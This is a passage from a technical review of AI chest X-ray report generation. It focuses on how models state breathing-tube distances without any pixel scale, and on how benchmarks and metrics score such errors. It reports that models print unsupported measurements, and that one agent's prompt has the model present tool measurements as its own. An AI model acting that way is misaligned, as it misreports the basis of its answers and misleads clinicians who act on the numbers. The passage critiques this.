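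Testing on X-rays from a second hospital could help rule out the shortcut. Heiman and colleagues repeated the test on X-rays from Stanford, but only 4 to 18 of each model's tube reports overlapped with the radiologists'. The researchers also give only the composite score for distances.

The ranking changes under root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives more weight to large mistakes than MAE does. CarinaNet+ has an RMSE of 1.60 cm, RaDialog 1.24 cm and a constant guess about 1.70 cm. CarinaNet+ has the scale but does little better than the guess by this measure, because it occasionally picks the wrong tube and misses by many centimetres. Correcting RaDialog's drafts lowered their MAE from 0.99 to 0.86 cm but raised their RMSE from 1.24 to 1.54 cm.

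The opposite happens when the task is to recognise misplaced tubes. Heiman and colleagues report how many of the well-placed tubes each model classed as well placed, along with the balanced accuracy, which averages that share with the share of misplaced tubes recognised as misplaced. From these two figures one can work out the second share:

| Model | Misplaced tubes recognised before correction | After correction |
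|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 3% | 77% |
| MedVersa | 26% | 77% |
| RaDialog | 29% | 78% |

RaDialog's mean absolute error (MAE) improved by only 0.13 cm, but the share of misplaced tubes it recognised rose from 29% to 78%. Some of that gain may come from drafts that mentioned a tube without its position, which the researchers counted as "correct" by default. But a model whose figures stay close to the typical distance would produce the same pattern. Such a model would have a moderate average error because most tubes are near the typical position, and it would miss most of those that are not.

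RaDialog's 0.99 cm is therefore weak evidence that it measures anything, and the tool's 0.94 cm is equally weak evidence that knowing the scale helps little. The choice of limits also affects the shares in the table, but that is a scoring issue.

### Later results in centimetres

Lu and colleagues come closest to testing distances alone. Of their 244 test questions about lengths in real X-rays, 223 ask how far the tip of an airway tube is from the carina. The models must answer without the pixel spacing.

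The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Hulu-4B, in two ways. One method used only X-rays. In the other, DiCT, a model that sees CT scans first guided the X-ray model's written reasoning.

| Model | Before training | X-ray training only | DiCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.49 cm | 1.44 cm | 1.41 cm |
| Hulu-4B | 1.56 cm | 1.34 cm | 1.38 cm |

Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B gave a usable answer to only 145 of the 244 questions, so its first figure covers only those 145. After training, both models answered every question.

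After either form of training, both models' errors are close to the 1.36 cm that a constant guess would achieve on MIMIC-CXR. The paper includes no such baseline for its own test set, whose distances may vary more or less than those in MIMIC-CXR.

The reward used in training may have encouraged guessing. For a true length m and an answer m̂, both in millimetres, it is

exp(−|m̂ − m| / max(5, 0.2m))

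If the true distance is 40 mm, an exact answer earns 1, an answer 8 mm off earns 0.37, and an answer 24 mm off earns 0.05. A model that can't determine the distance does best by guessing a value in the range where true distances are most common. Qwen3-VL-4B's large improvement is consistent with learning typical distances, although it may also have learned to use the anatomy.

In one example, the model first estimates a mass at 40 mm, then revises it to 30 mm after reasoning about an imagined CT scan. Lu and colleagues note that this halved the error, which implies a true size of 20 mm. But the model received no new information about scale between the two answers, so the revision could reflect what it had learned about typical masses.

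The benchmark *MedVision* also reports numerical errors for recent open models, but its prompts include the pixel size, so the results can't show how accurately models measure without it.

### An emergency department comparison

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five models on X-rays of 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists rated the AI-written reports and the original ones without knowing which was which. They counted a report as hallucinated if it contained anything that could not come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image or the patient's history. The definition explicitly includes sizes and distances that the models had no way to support. A measurement that was right by chance would therefore still count as hallucinated, just as it would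 still count as an unsupported measurement.

| Source of the report | Ratings that found a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% |

The result for AIRead, a commercial model, is encouraging. It avoided hallucinations and still wrote reports that were clinically acceptable more often than the radiologists' (84.5% against 74.3%).

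However, the study's rates combine every kind of hallucination, not just invented distances. The published examples for MAIRA-2 and MedVersa are a comparison with an earlier X-ray and a statement about contacting a physician. Lim and colleagues don't report how many patients had a breathing tube, but there were probably few, since these were the first X-rays of people who had come in with fever or breathing problems. They also excluded the three patients whose original reports contained measurements. The rates are therefore little evidence of how often a model invents a distance when there is a tube to describe, and no evidence of how wrong that distance is.

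### Tests of general-purpose models

*Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 on 4,813 X-rays from the catheter dataset that Tang and colleagues had annotated. The models had to detect whether each tube or catheter was present and classify its position as normal or abnormal, but they did not have to give a distance.

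Gemini was good at finding breathing tubes, with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. But all three models were close to chance at judging position for every device, with balanced accuracies between 0.41 and 0.53. Only 10 of the 1,276 breathing tubes were in an abnormal position, so the results for that device are very uncertain.

The missing scale probably isn't the main cause of this failure. Two radiologists outperformed the models on 377 of the same JPEG images, which they viewed on laptops without zoom or a medical image viewer. They scored between 0.26 and 0.63 on device position, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the models scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The study also counted slightly misplaced devices as normal, so the exact distance mattered less.

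In a smaller test, GPT-4o found between 32% and 80% of the breathing tubes, depending on which of three differently worded prompts it received. A study that measures distance errors only on the tubes a model finds would therefore use a different set of images for each prompt.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) likewise scores its drafts on the presence, tip location, placement and change of each tube, not on distances in centimetres. None of these newer tests gives a centimetre error for a frontier model. The nearest figure is the 2.35 cm error for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was probably calculated from a handful of tubes.

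## What changes when the scale is supplied or the number left out

Developers can supply the missing scale or keep distances out of the draft. To supply it, they can write the pixel spacing into the prompt, hand the measurement to a specialised detector, or give the model access to the original file. With all three, the distance can still be wrong if the model or detector mislocates the tube's tip or the carina.

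### Writing the spacing into the prompt

*MedVision* draws on 22 public image collections and includes only types of image whose files record physical spacing. The researchers needed the spacing to calculate the correct answers in millimetres. Given the image size and the pixel size, the model locates the two landmarks, as fractions of the image's width and height, and calculates

distance = √( ((x₂ − x₁) × W × a)² + ((y₂ − y₁) × H × b)² )

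where W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, and a and b are the width and height of one pixel in millimetres.

The formula needs both pixel dimensions because some models stretch every image into a square. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, stretches images to 896 by 896 pixels. In the earlier example of an X-ray with 3,056 rows and 2,544 columns, mistakenly using the pixel's width to convert a vertical gap of 3.7 cm would then give 3.1 cm.

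Stretching doesn't change the physical size of the whole image, which is W × a by H × b. A prompt could therefore state that size instead, here 35.4 by 42.5 cm, which would stay correct after any resizing that doesn't crop or pad the image.

The table shows some of the results on 1,100 distance questions. All the models received the spacing.

| Model | Average error | Average relative error | Answers within 10% |
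|---|---|---|---|
| MedVision-V0 (fine-tuned) | 3.6 mm | 6.4% | 81.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0 mm | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Gemma4 | 23.8 mm | 37.9% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 63.6 m | 96,542% | 0.5% |

Supplying the scale is of little use to a model that hasn't learned to measure with it. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest relative error of the 17 models tested without further training. Qwen2.5-VL was off by an average of 64 metres, probably because of faulty arithmetic. MedVision-V0 is Qwen2.5-VL after training on 121,000 examples from the benchmark.

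MedVision-V0 still misplaced landmarks by an average of 1.5% of the image's diagonal, and its arithmetic on distances was off by 1.4%. A variant trained to pass the calculation to a software tool eliminated the arithmetic error, but its distances were off by 6.7%, no better than before. The difficulty of locating landmarks therefore mainly limits the model's accuracy.

*MedVision* contains no chest X-rays. Its distance questions use side-view X-rays of the skull and MRI scans of fetal brains, so applying its results to breathing tubes is an inference. On a square chest X-ray 35.4 cm wide, an error of 1.5% of the diagonal is 7.5 mm. The specialised program from Chen and colleagues was more precise, misplacing the tube's tip by 4.1 mm and the carina by 4.8 mm. Training on chest X-rays might bring a model to that level, although the carina on a portable X-ray is probably harder to locate than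 most landmarks on a skull.

### When an error changes the decision

An average error doesn't show how often a measurement leads to the wrong decision, so *MedVision* also analyses clinical decision agreement. The researchers used the same published limits to sort the predicted and true measurements into categories, then checked whether the categories matched. They scored agreement with a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and confusing distant categories lowers the score more than confusing neighbouring ones.

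| Decision | Based on | MedVision-V0 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper jaw position | Angle | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Lower jaw position | Angle | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Kidney tumour stage | Size in mm | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Only the kidney decision depends on scale. Kidney tumour stages change at 40, 70 and 100 mm, and MedVision-V0 assigned 66% of the measurements to the correct stage. Its size estimates were off by 12.5 mm on average. An error of that size would not change the stage of a 55 mm tumour, but it could easily change the stage of one near a limit.

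The models did worse on the jaw decisions, although an angle needs no scale as long as the image keeps its proportions. MedVision-V0's angles were off by 4.7 degrees on average, and the normal range for each angle is only 4 degrees wide. Measurement errors matter less for breathing tubes because the usual safe range is 4 cm wide, about seven times the average error of a good detector. Most tubes near the middle of that range would still be classified correctly.

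### Detectors for the tube and the carina

Networks that locate the tube and the carina are older than most of the report-generating models discussed here. They output two points, and ordinary software multiplies the distance in pixels between them by the pixel spacing.

Two intensive care doctors marked up images for Chen and colleagues' 2022 program, outlining the end of each tube with four points and the carina, where the windpipe divides, with nine. A network learned to predict these outlines and a small box around each landmark. The program combines the two predictions. If their positions for the carina are more than 100 pixels apart, it uses the one from the outline, because outline predictions were less precise on average but had fewer large errors.

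The program's distance was off by 5.5 mm on average. It was within 10 mm of the doctors' value in 84.2% of images and within 15 mm in 92.8%. The program also agreed with the doctors in 88% of cases on whether the tube was between 2 and 7 cm above the carina.

However, that agreement comes mostly from well-placed tubes. The doctors' marks put 440 of the 1,842 tubes outside the range. Even with the correct scale and a small average error, the program recognised only 318 of those 440 (72%). It classed 107 as suitable and failed to detect a landmark in the other 15.

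Oliver and colleagues reduced this risk in CarinaNet by taking the detector's confidence into account. They had converted their X-rays from DICOM to PNG, like many other groups, but first saved the pixel spacing from each file. CarinaNet gives each landmark a confidence score, and the lower of the two scores, C, determines the uncertainty of the distance in centimetres:

U = 0.1 + 4.2 × e^(−3.3C)

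The software flags a tube as too low if the measured distance minus U is less than 2 cm. For example, a distance of 2.5 cm passes at a confidence of 0.9, where U is 0.3 cm. At a confidence of 0.5, U is 0.9 cm and the software flags the tube.

A doctor working alone detected 76% of the low tubes, and CarinaNet detected 85%. Flagging a tube whenever either did raised the share to 91%, but false alarms also rose, from 1% to 13% of the tubes that were not too low. That seems reasonable for a tool that only prompts someone to look again, but less so for a report that staff might act on directly.

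### Newer detectors and commercial tools

*Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 studies published up to June 2026. One group's measurements of the tube-to-carina distance differed from the reference by 0.48 to 0.60 cm, about as much as radiologists differ from each other. Errors in locating the tip ranged from 2.6 to 8.2 mm across studies. The review attributes this spread partly to differences in patients, image quality and how each group marked the landmarks, so the figures don't show which method is best.

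The review also cites a commercial system that raised clinicians' accuracy at detecting critical tube misplacements from 79.3% to 89.0%. Some intensive care units already use such tools, but Wang and colleagues conclude that most published models are not yet good enough for clinical use, partly because few have proved reliable across hospitals.

A model can perform much worse at a new hospital. In Bangkok, Wongveerasin and colleagues took a model that had won a competition for classifying tubes and catheters and tested it on images from their own intensive care patients. Its area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.967 on the competition images to 0.70 on the local ones.

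The revised model marked each device separately, so the software could measure the distance from the tube's tip to the carina. A rule then changed "normal" to "borderline" if the distance was below 3.5 cm or above 7 cm. With the rule, the AUC for breathing tubes rose from 0.71 to 0.86, which recovered much of the performance the classifier had lost at the new hospital. Two senior trainee radiologists scored similarly on their own (0.83 and 0.85) and reached 0.92 and 0.89 with the software's help, although only the first trainee's improvement was statistically significant.

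*Comp2Comp* (2026) describes a CT program, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that takes its scale from the file header. The program finds the widest point of the abdominal aorta, part of the body's main artery, measures the diameter there in voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), and multiplies it by the voxel spacing in the header. CT files consistently include this spacing, but chest X-ray files do so less reliably. A program that measures tube placement on chest X-rays also has to establish whether the spacing refers to the detector or to the patient.

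### Agents that read the header

An agent is a model that can call software tools, for example to open a file or run a measurement. An agent with access to the original DICOM file can read the pixel spacing from it, so nobody has to put the spacing in the prompt.

In *ABRA*, Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as agents in a working radiology viewer. The benchmark has 655 tasks on CT and breast MRI scans. The agent starts each task with only the instructions and a description of the current view. It must request pixels and header data through tools, six of which return header fields or other information about the scan and the viewer.

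The agents handled the tools well but did much worse when they had to outline an abnormality on a CT scan, where their results scored 0 to 25%. When a simulated detector supplied the location, the same models scored 69 to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 2% to 100%.

All ten models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may be better at locating findings. Outlining a lung nodule in a CT scan also differs from finding the tip of a tube. Still, the results suggest that for breathing tubes it would be practical for the agent to look up the spacing, a specialised detector to supply the two points, and a program to calculate the distance. The program should probably also insert the number into the report, since Maksudov and colleagues found that some smaller models altered findings from the simulated detector that they should have passed on unchanged.

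An agent can also rely too much on the header. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave models pairs of CT series, some of them defective, with a header summary that falsely described the pair as complete. In some tests, the prompt warned that the summary might be wrong. The paper measured how often a model accepted a pair that it had rejected on the images alone. It reports that a model's decision changes with the way it receives the images and the header data.

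A distance calculated from the wrong pixel spacing would not look unusual. A program can catch large errors by calculating the detector's width. For example, 2,544 columns spaced 0.139 mm apart give a width of 35.4 cm, which is plausible for an adult chest X-ray. If the header gave half that spacing, the width would be 17.7 cm and the program could withhold the distance. The check would miss a smaller error, such as 0.160 mm instead of 0.139 mm, because the resulting width of 40.7 cm is also plausible.

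Readers also need to know where a number came from. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), a chest X-ray agent that receives measurements from tools, prompts its model to answer as if it had examined the image and made the measurements itself. The prompt rules out phrases such as "based on the provided data". This may make the answers read more naturally, but readers cannot tell a tool's measurement from a guess. A report could instead state that software measured the distance using the pixel spacing in the image file.

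### Leaving the number out

Without a scale, the model can still report a position such as "mid trachea". Wang and colleagues define correct placement in those terms, without a figure in centimetres.

One way to produce such reports is to edit the ones used for training. Suppose a radiologist wrote that a tube ends 4.2 cm above the carina. The table shows three possible edits.

| Edit | Resulting sentence | Drawback |
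|---|---|---|
| Delete the distance | "The tube ends above the carina." | Describes tubes at 1 cm and 8 cm in the same way |
| Replace it with a position | "The tube ends in the mid trachea." | Someone has to determine the position |
| State that the scale is missing | "The tube ends above the carina. Distance not measured because the image has no scale." | Leaves the measuring to the reader |

The second edit gives the reader the most information, but the obvious way to automate it would produce labels that still depend on the scale. A program could label tubes 3 to 7 cm above the carina as well placed and tubes less than 3 cm above it as low. In the earlier example of two patients whose X-rays look identical, the smaller patient's tube is 2.7 cm above the carina and the larger patient's is 3.24 cm. The program would label the first tube low and the second well placed, and no model could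 learn to tell them apart from the image.

Labels based on anatomy avoid this problem. Wongveerasin and colleagues reproduce the rules behind the public catheter dataset, which classify a breathing tube by nearby structures:

- **Normal:** the tip is above the upper edge of the aortic arch, the curve of the main artery above the heart, or at least two posterior ribs above the carina.
- **Borderline:** the tip is lower than that, or more than twice the two-rib distance above the carina.
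- **Abnormal:** the tip is at or below the carina, or level with the first chest vertebra or higher.

The rules give the two-rib distance as about 3.5 cm, but an annotator can apply them without measuring in centimetres. The tips in the two identical X-rays would be in the same position relative to the ribs, so they would receive the same label. Judging position by the ribs may suit the patients better than a fixed limit, because a smaller person usually has a shorter windpipe.

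To train a model to give distances only when it has the scale, developers could keep the radiologist's distance in examples that include the pixel spacing and replace it in the others with a position or a statement that the scale is missing. The model could then learn to tell the two cases apart, as MAIRA-2 did with side views.

A program can also enforce the rule after the model writes its draft. If the input contained no spacing, the program searches for values in centimetres or millimetres and removes them. This requires no retraining, and FactCheXcker already rewrites distances in finished drafts in a similar way. The program would need an exception for distances that the draft correctly quotes from an earlier report.

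A missing distance should not suggest that the tube is well placed. *X-Ragent* (2026), a system that uses software tools to reason about chest X-rays, applies this principle to three other measurements, including the cardiothoracic ratio. It provides them only if the X-ray is a PA view and the organ outlines pass a quality check. Otherwise it treats them as unavailable, not as normal. The PA condition would exclude most patients with a breathing tube, so software for tubes would need different conditions, such as valid pixel spacing and confident detection of both landmarks.

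### What readers lose without the number

The number matters most when staff have to move the tube. If the tip is 1 cm above the carina and they want it at 5 cm, they need to withdraw the tube 4 cm. If the report gives only "too low", they have to work out that distance themselves. Chen and colleagues describe adjusting the tube according to the measured distance as part of normal care.

A distance also lets readers apply their own lower limit, whether that is 2 cm or 3.5 cm. If the writer reports only "satisfactory", readers can't tell which limit the writer used.

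In young children, a few millimetres can matter. *Concordance Between Anthropometric Formula Predictions and Chest Radiograph-Confirmed Endotracheal Tube Depth*, a study of infants in Saudi Arabia, recorded the distance to the nearest millimetre with calibrated software. Two reviewers measured each X-ray separately, following a procedure for resolving differences of more than 2 mm. The study excluded 28 X-rays because of poor image quality or positioning. Words such as "mid trachea" can't replace these measurements, which a model can't provide without scale.

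Leaving out the number matters little to a radiologist who has the original image open, because the viewer's ruler gives the distance in a few clicks. It matters more to a bedside doctor who reads only the text, but that doctor is also the least able to notice that a stated distance is a guess. If the software has no scale, leaving out the number is safer than printing one. Hospitals will often still have the DICOM file with a valid pixel spacing, and measuring the distance from that file is better than omitting it or guessing.

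### Missing scale compared with poor localisation

Supplying the scale helps more when the system locates the two points accurately. In the earlier example, where a model estimates the scale from anatomy, the 10% uncertainty adds an error of 0.40 cm to a 4 cm distance.

The 5.5 mm average error of the program from Chen and colleagues has a standard deviation of 6.3 mm, so its root-mean-square error is

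√(5.5² + 6.3²) = 8.4 mm

The table combines the two sources of error, again treating them as independent. The third row is a hypothetical better detector.

| Localisation | Error without the scale | Error with the scale | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarinaNet+, 1.60 cm | 1.65 cm | 1.60 cm | 3% |
| Chen and colleagues, 0.84 cm | 0.93 cm | 0.84 cm | 10% |
| Better detector, 0.30 cm | 0.50 cm | 0.30 cm | 40% |
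| Perfect localisation | 0.40 cm | 0 cm | 100% |

Guessing the same distance every time gives a root-mean-square error of about 1.70 cm. Locating the points as accurately as the program from Chen and colleagues does, and estimating the scale from anatomy, would reduce the error to 0.93 cm. Adding the exact scale would reduce it by only another 0.09 cm. The exact scale helps more with longer distances. At 7.5 cm, it would lower the error from 1.13 to 0.84 cm.

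The missing scale is therefore probably not the only problem for the models that Lu and colleagues trained on X-rays. Their average errors were still between 1.3 and 1.5 cm. A model that located landmarks as accurately as the 2022 program, with a scale uncertainty of 10%, should have an average error of no more than about 0.9 cm on a 4 cm distance. The comparison is rough, because the test images differ and Lu and colleagues measured error against distances in radiologists' reports. But the gap suggests that their models locate the landmarks poorly, make little use of anatomy to judge size, or both.

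These calculations favour the model without scale, because they assume that it estimates size from anatomy and that its errors vary randomly from patient to patient. If it instead uses a pixel shortcut that overestimates every distance at a new hospital by 15%, a tube at 4 cm will always be measured about 0.6 cm too high. Using the pixel spacing in the header would correct that error, but better localisation would not.

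## How such errors should be identified and weighted in evaluation

An evaluator has to decide whether the model had any way to measure each distance in a drafted report, and how heavily to count the error if the model had none or the figure is wrong. Most published metrics only check whether the draft matches a radiologist's report, so a lucky guess counts as correct.

### Identifying the error

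Four steps separate unsupported measurements from measurement errors:

1. Extract every stated value, with its unit and the object it describes.
2. Class the value as scale-dependent or scale-free.
3. Check whether the model received a scale.
4. Compare the value with the reference.

The comparison comes last because the other steps need only the draft and a record of the model's inputs. An evaluator can therefore find unsupported measurements even when no radiologist has measured the X-ray.

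To automate the extraction, Heiman and colleagues kept reports that contained "cm", "mm", "measure" or the units written out, then had GPT-4o mini list the objects with stated sizes or distances. For the breathing tube, they used another prompt to extract the distance as a single number. They instructed the model to replace a range with its upper end, so "3–4 cm" became 4 cm, and to read "less than 2 cm" as 2 cm.

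These rules simplify the comparison but discard any uncertainty the draft expressed. If the tube sat at 3.0 cm, a draft that gave 3 to 4 cm would be counted as 1 cm off. Recording both ends of the range would avoid this. The keywords also leave out inches, the unit used in the RadFlag study's tube example.

The table classes some typical statements. The three with numbers come from report sentences that Heiman and colleagues list.

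| Statement | Class | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tube tip "4.3 cm above the carina" | Scale-dependent | Did the model have a scale? |
| Catheter "should be retracted 2 cm" | Scale-dependent | Did the model have a scale? |
| Lesion "measured 11 mm" at the last examination | Quoted from an earlier report | Does that report give 11 mm? |
| Tube tip in the mid trachea | Scale-free | Does the image agree? |
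| Heart more than half as wide as the chest | Scale-free | Does the image agree? |

Advice to retract a catheter by a specific distance is easy to overlook because it describes an action rather than a finding. But if the model had no scale, staff who followed the advice would move the catheter by a guessed distance.

"Good position" is harder to classify. It contains no number, but a reader may take it to mean that the tube's tip is 3 to 7 cm above the carina, which can't be checked without scale. Judging the position by the ribs or the length of the windpipe doesn't require scale. The simplest solution is to leave such phrases out of the count of unsupported measurements and score them only on whether the tube was well placed.

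A model has a scale if its input includes the correct pixel spacing for the resized image, a visible ruler, or a distance that software measured using the file header. An earlier image with a measured distance also provides a scale if both images have the same scale. But a model can receive the pixel spacing and still guess. Doubling the stated spacing, as described earlier, would show whether the model uses it.

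The draft and the reference should both give lengths on the detector or both in the patient, so that the evaluator can compare them. If a tube in the draft doesn't exist, the evaluator should record a false device rather than a measurement error.

### What reviewers delete

Bannur and colleagues made a similar distinction in their instructions for reviewing MAIRA-2's drafts. They told the reviewer, a chest radiologist, to delete any statement that was entirely false, nonsensical or "not knowable from image", and to edit smaller mistakes. The reviewer then rated the effect of each correction on the patient's treatment, so a statement could require deletion even if it was harmless.

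The instructions define three levels of clinical implication. The tube examples in the table are illustrations, not part of the instructions.

| Level | Definition | Possible tube example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Serious omission or misreading, serious harm to treatment, or possible death | 4.5 cm written for a tube at 1.5 cm |
| Minor | The patient is unlikely to get worse, but the error may cause extra scans, delay or confusion | 2.5 cm written for a tube at 3.7 cm, which leads to an unnecessary X-ray |
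| None | Unlikely to affect treatment, or only a matter of style | 4.5 cm written for a tube at 3.7 cm |

The radiologist reviewed 20 reports containing 135 sentences and accepted 123 unchanged. The 25 corrections were 12 additions, 11 edits and two deletions, and none concerned a distance. Both deletions removed the sentence "The bony structures are intact", which contradicted other sentences in the same reports.

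One draft reported that infiltrates, which are hazy areas in the lungs, had improved, although there was no earlier X-ray for comparison. The radiologist removed the claim of improvement and kept the finding of infiltrates. Another draft inferred from surgical clips that the patient's gallbladder had been removed, and the radiologist changed this to "prior abdominal surgery". Replacing "3.7 cm above the carina" with "mid trachea" would be the same kind of correction, because it keeps only what the image can support.

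Bannur and colleagues also applied the idea to a true statement. For another X-ray in their comparison of MAIRA-2 with Med-Gemini, Med-Gemini's draft mentioned an increased front-to-back diameter of the chest. They accepted that this was not false but considered it a likely hallucination, because the diameter is visible only from the side and Med-Gemini had not been trained on side views. By that reasoning, a measurement of 3.7 cm from a model without a scale is also a hallucination, even if it is correct.

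### How common metrics treat a wrong distance

The oldest metrics count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and BLEU-4 counts shared runs of one to four words. Suppose the reference sentence is "The endotracheal tube ends 3.7 cm above the carina", and the draft differs only in the number. Eight of the nine words match, so ROUGE-L is 8/9, or 0.89. The table gives the scores for four cases, with each number counted as one word and punctuation ignored.

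| Draft and true distance | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "4.5 cm above the carina", true distance 3.7 cm | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "4.5 cm above the carina", true distance 1.5 cm | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "3.7 cm above the carina", true distance 3.7 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "in the mid trachea", true distance 3.7 cm | **0.59** | **0.32** |

Word-overlap metrics give a harmless error and a dangerous one the same score, and they give the lowest score to the draft that leaves out the unsupported number. A developer who selected models by these metrics would therefore favour those that write a distance, regardless of its value.

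CheXbert, a program that labels reports, has the opposite weakness. It assigns 14 labels to each report, and the evaluator compares the draft's labels with the reference's. Sharma and colleagues point out that a single label, "support devices", covers all lines and tubes as well as equipment such as electrodes and screws. All four drafts in the table should receive that label, so their scores would not differ.

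RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues developed alongside MAIRA-2, compares reports by meaning. A language model splits the draft and the reference report into sentences with one finding each, then judges whether the other report logically supports each sentence. Logical precision is the share of the draft's sentences that the reference supports, and logical recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the draft supports.

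Suppose both reports have six sentences and differ only in the tube's distance, which is 4.5 cm in the draft and 3.7 cm in the reference. Neither report supports the other's distance, so precision and recall are both 5/6, or 83%. The scores would be the same if the reference distance were 1.5 cm. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that RadFact does not grade severity and that it penalises partly correct sentences. If the draft instead has "mid trachea" and the language model classifies it as supported by the reference, precision rises to 100% while recall stays at 83%, so RadFact can favour the cautious wording, unlike the word-overlap metrics.

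Strict logical scoring also penalizes many sentences a radiologist would accept. On the dataset that supplied the 20 reviewed reports, RadFact's scores were a little above 70%, whereas the radiologist accepted 91% of the sentences. The radiologist saw only a small sample, but the gap suggests many of the mismatches don't matter clinically.

Other metrics have a language model count errors. CheXprompt uses GPT-4 to count both total errors and clinically significant ones. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the prompt for GREEN, a similar metric. The prompt lists six categories of error: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. CheXprompt follows a similar scheme.

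None of GREEN's six error categories is for measurements. The language model that applies them could count a wrong tube distance as a wrong location, or count no error because both reports place the tube above the carina. It must also separate significant from insignificant errors, but GREEN's prompt gives no safe range for tube position. Two judges could both follow the prompt and still score the same wrong distance differently.

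### Newer metrics that weigh severity

Metrics from 2026 give more weight to the consequences of errors. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) argues that a single score can't separate significant from insignificant errors, because both may lower it by the same amount. It uses ReEvalMed, a benchmark of 400 pairs of reports, half of which test whether a metric detects clinically significant errors and half whether it avoids penalizing harmless differences. For tube distances, a suitable metric would penalize 4.5 cm written in place of 1.5 cm, but not in place of 3.7 cm.

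*CRIMSON* (2026) weights each finding by its clinical significance and produces a score between −1 and 1. A perfect report scores 1. If the patient has abnormal findings, a draft no more informative than a standard normal report scores 0, and one with more weighted errors than correct findings scores below 0. The zero point therefore shows whether a draft is better than a template. The equivalent for tube distances would be comparing a model with a guess that is the same for every image.

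The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, proposes a framework called C6 whose weights hospitals could adjust. An emergency department might put more weight on urgent findings, and a cancer clinic on precise descriptions and changes over time. An intensive care unit could likewise weight tube errors heavily. However, hospitals with different weights could no longer compare their total scores.

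Evaluators still need to check the inputs with any of these approaches. If a metric scores only the agreement between two reports, weighting by severity penalizes a dangerous guess more heavily but still gives a lucky guess full marks.

### Testing a metric with planted errors

Developers can test how a metric handles distances by changing the numbers in real reports. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o in *ReXErr* to insert 12 kinds of error into MIMIC-CXR reports, aiming for three per report. One kind, "change measurement", alters the value (for example, from 4.9 to 5.8 cm) or the unit (for example, from centimetres to millimetres). It appears in 5.9% of the altered training reports and 7.0% of the altered test reports.

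These figures understate how often tube distances change, because some changes fall under "change position of device". One example of that category in the prompt changes 4.9 cm to 3.5 cm. Another changes "appropriate position" to 2.5 cm and explains that an appropriately placed tube should be at least 4 cm above the carina, which is stricter than the usual minimum of 3 cm. To find all the tube distances, an evaluator would have to search both categories.

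The planted errors also differ greatly in importance. Changing 4.9 to 5.8 cm leaves the tube in the usual safe range, while changing 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm puts it almost at the carina. In one published example of the unit error, the findings were changed but the report's summary still gave 4.3 cm, a contradiction that a program could catch without the image. A clinician who reviewed 100 altered reports considered 83 of them plausible.

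Rao and colleagues label each sentence as correct, wrong or neutral. Neutral sentences refer to earlier scans or reports, so an algorithm could not judge them without more context. A distance from an image without scale raises a similar problem, but the scheme labels it correct if it matches the original report. *ReXErr* can therefore test whether a metric detects a wrong number, but not whether it detects an unsupported one. To test the latter, a dataset would also need correct distances paired with a record that the model had no scale.

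### Scoring placement instead of distance

For MAIRA-X, Sharma and colleagues developed a more specific framework, RAD-LT-EVAL. It uses a language model to convert each report into a structured list of lines and tubes, with the type, tip location, side, change and placement of each, then compares the draft's list with the original report's. On 115 reports that people had structured by hand, the extracted placements had an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

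A breathing tube counts as correctly placed if its tip is 2 to 7 cm above the carina. It counts as misplaced if the tip is outside that range, in a bronchus, in the gullet or above the top of the chest. If a draft gives 4.5 cm for a tube that is actually at 3.7 cm, both values are within the range and the metric records no error. If the tube is actually at 1.5 cm, the metric records a placement error because the draft reports a misplaced tube as correctly placed.

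However, the result depends on the limits set for tube position. If the tube sits at 2.5 cm and the draft puts it at 4.5 cm, RAD-LT-EVAL records no error. Heiman and colleagues use limits of 3 to 7 cm, so they would count the tube as misplaced and the draft as wrong.

An overall placement score can also hide the errors that matter most. Sharma and colleagues report separate F1 scores for placement and for incorrect placements. Across all lines and tubes in the Mayo Clinic test set, MAIRA-X scored 80% for placement but only 41% for incorrect placements, while MAIRA-2 scored 71% and 24%.

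### How far reviewers agree

Human review is often the standard for judging metrics, but reviewers disagree about what counts as an error. Three radiologists reviewed each report in the MAIRA-X study, where tube positioning made up 9% of flagged errors. Of the 671 sentences that any of them corrected or added, 553 (82%) involved only one reviewer. The share was slightly higher for the original reports (85%) than for the AI drafts (80%).

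The true disagreement was probably larger, because Sharma and colleagues counted reviewers as agreeing if they changed the same sentence, even in different ways. In one case, two radiologists corrected the position of a catheter's tip but named different veins. Reviewers also differed on severity, and trainees judged more reports to have critical errors than senior radiologists did.

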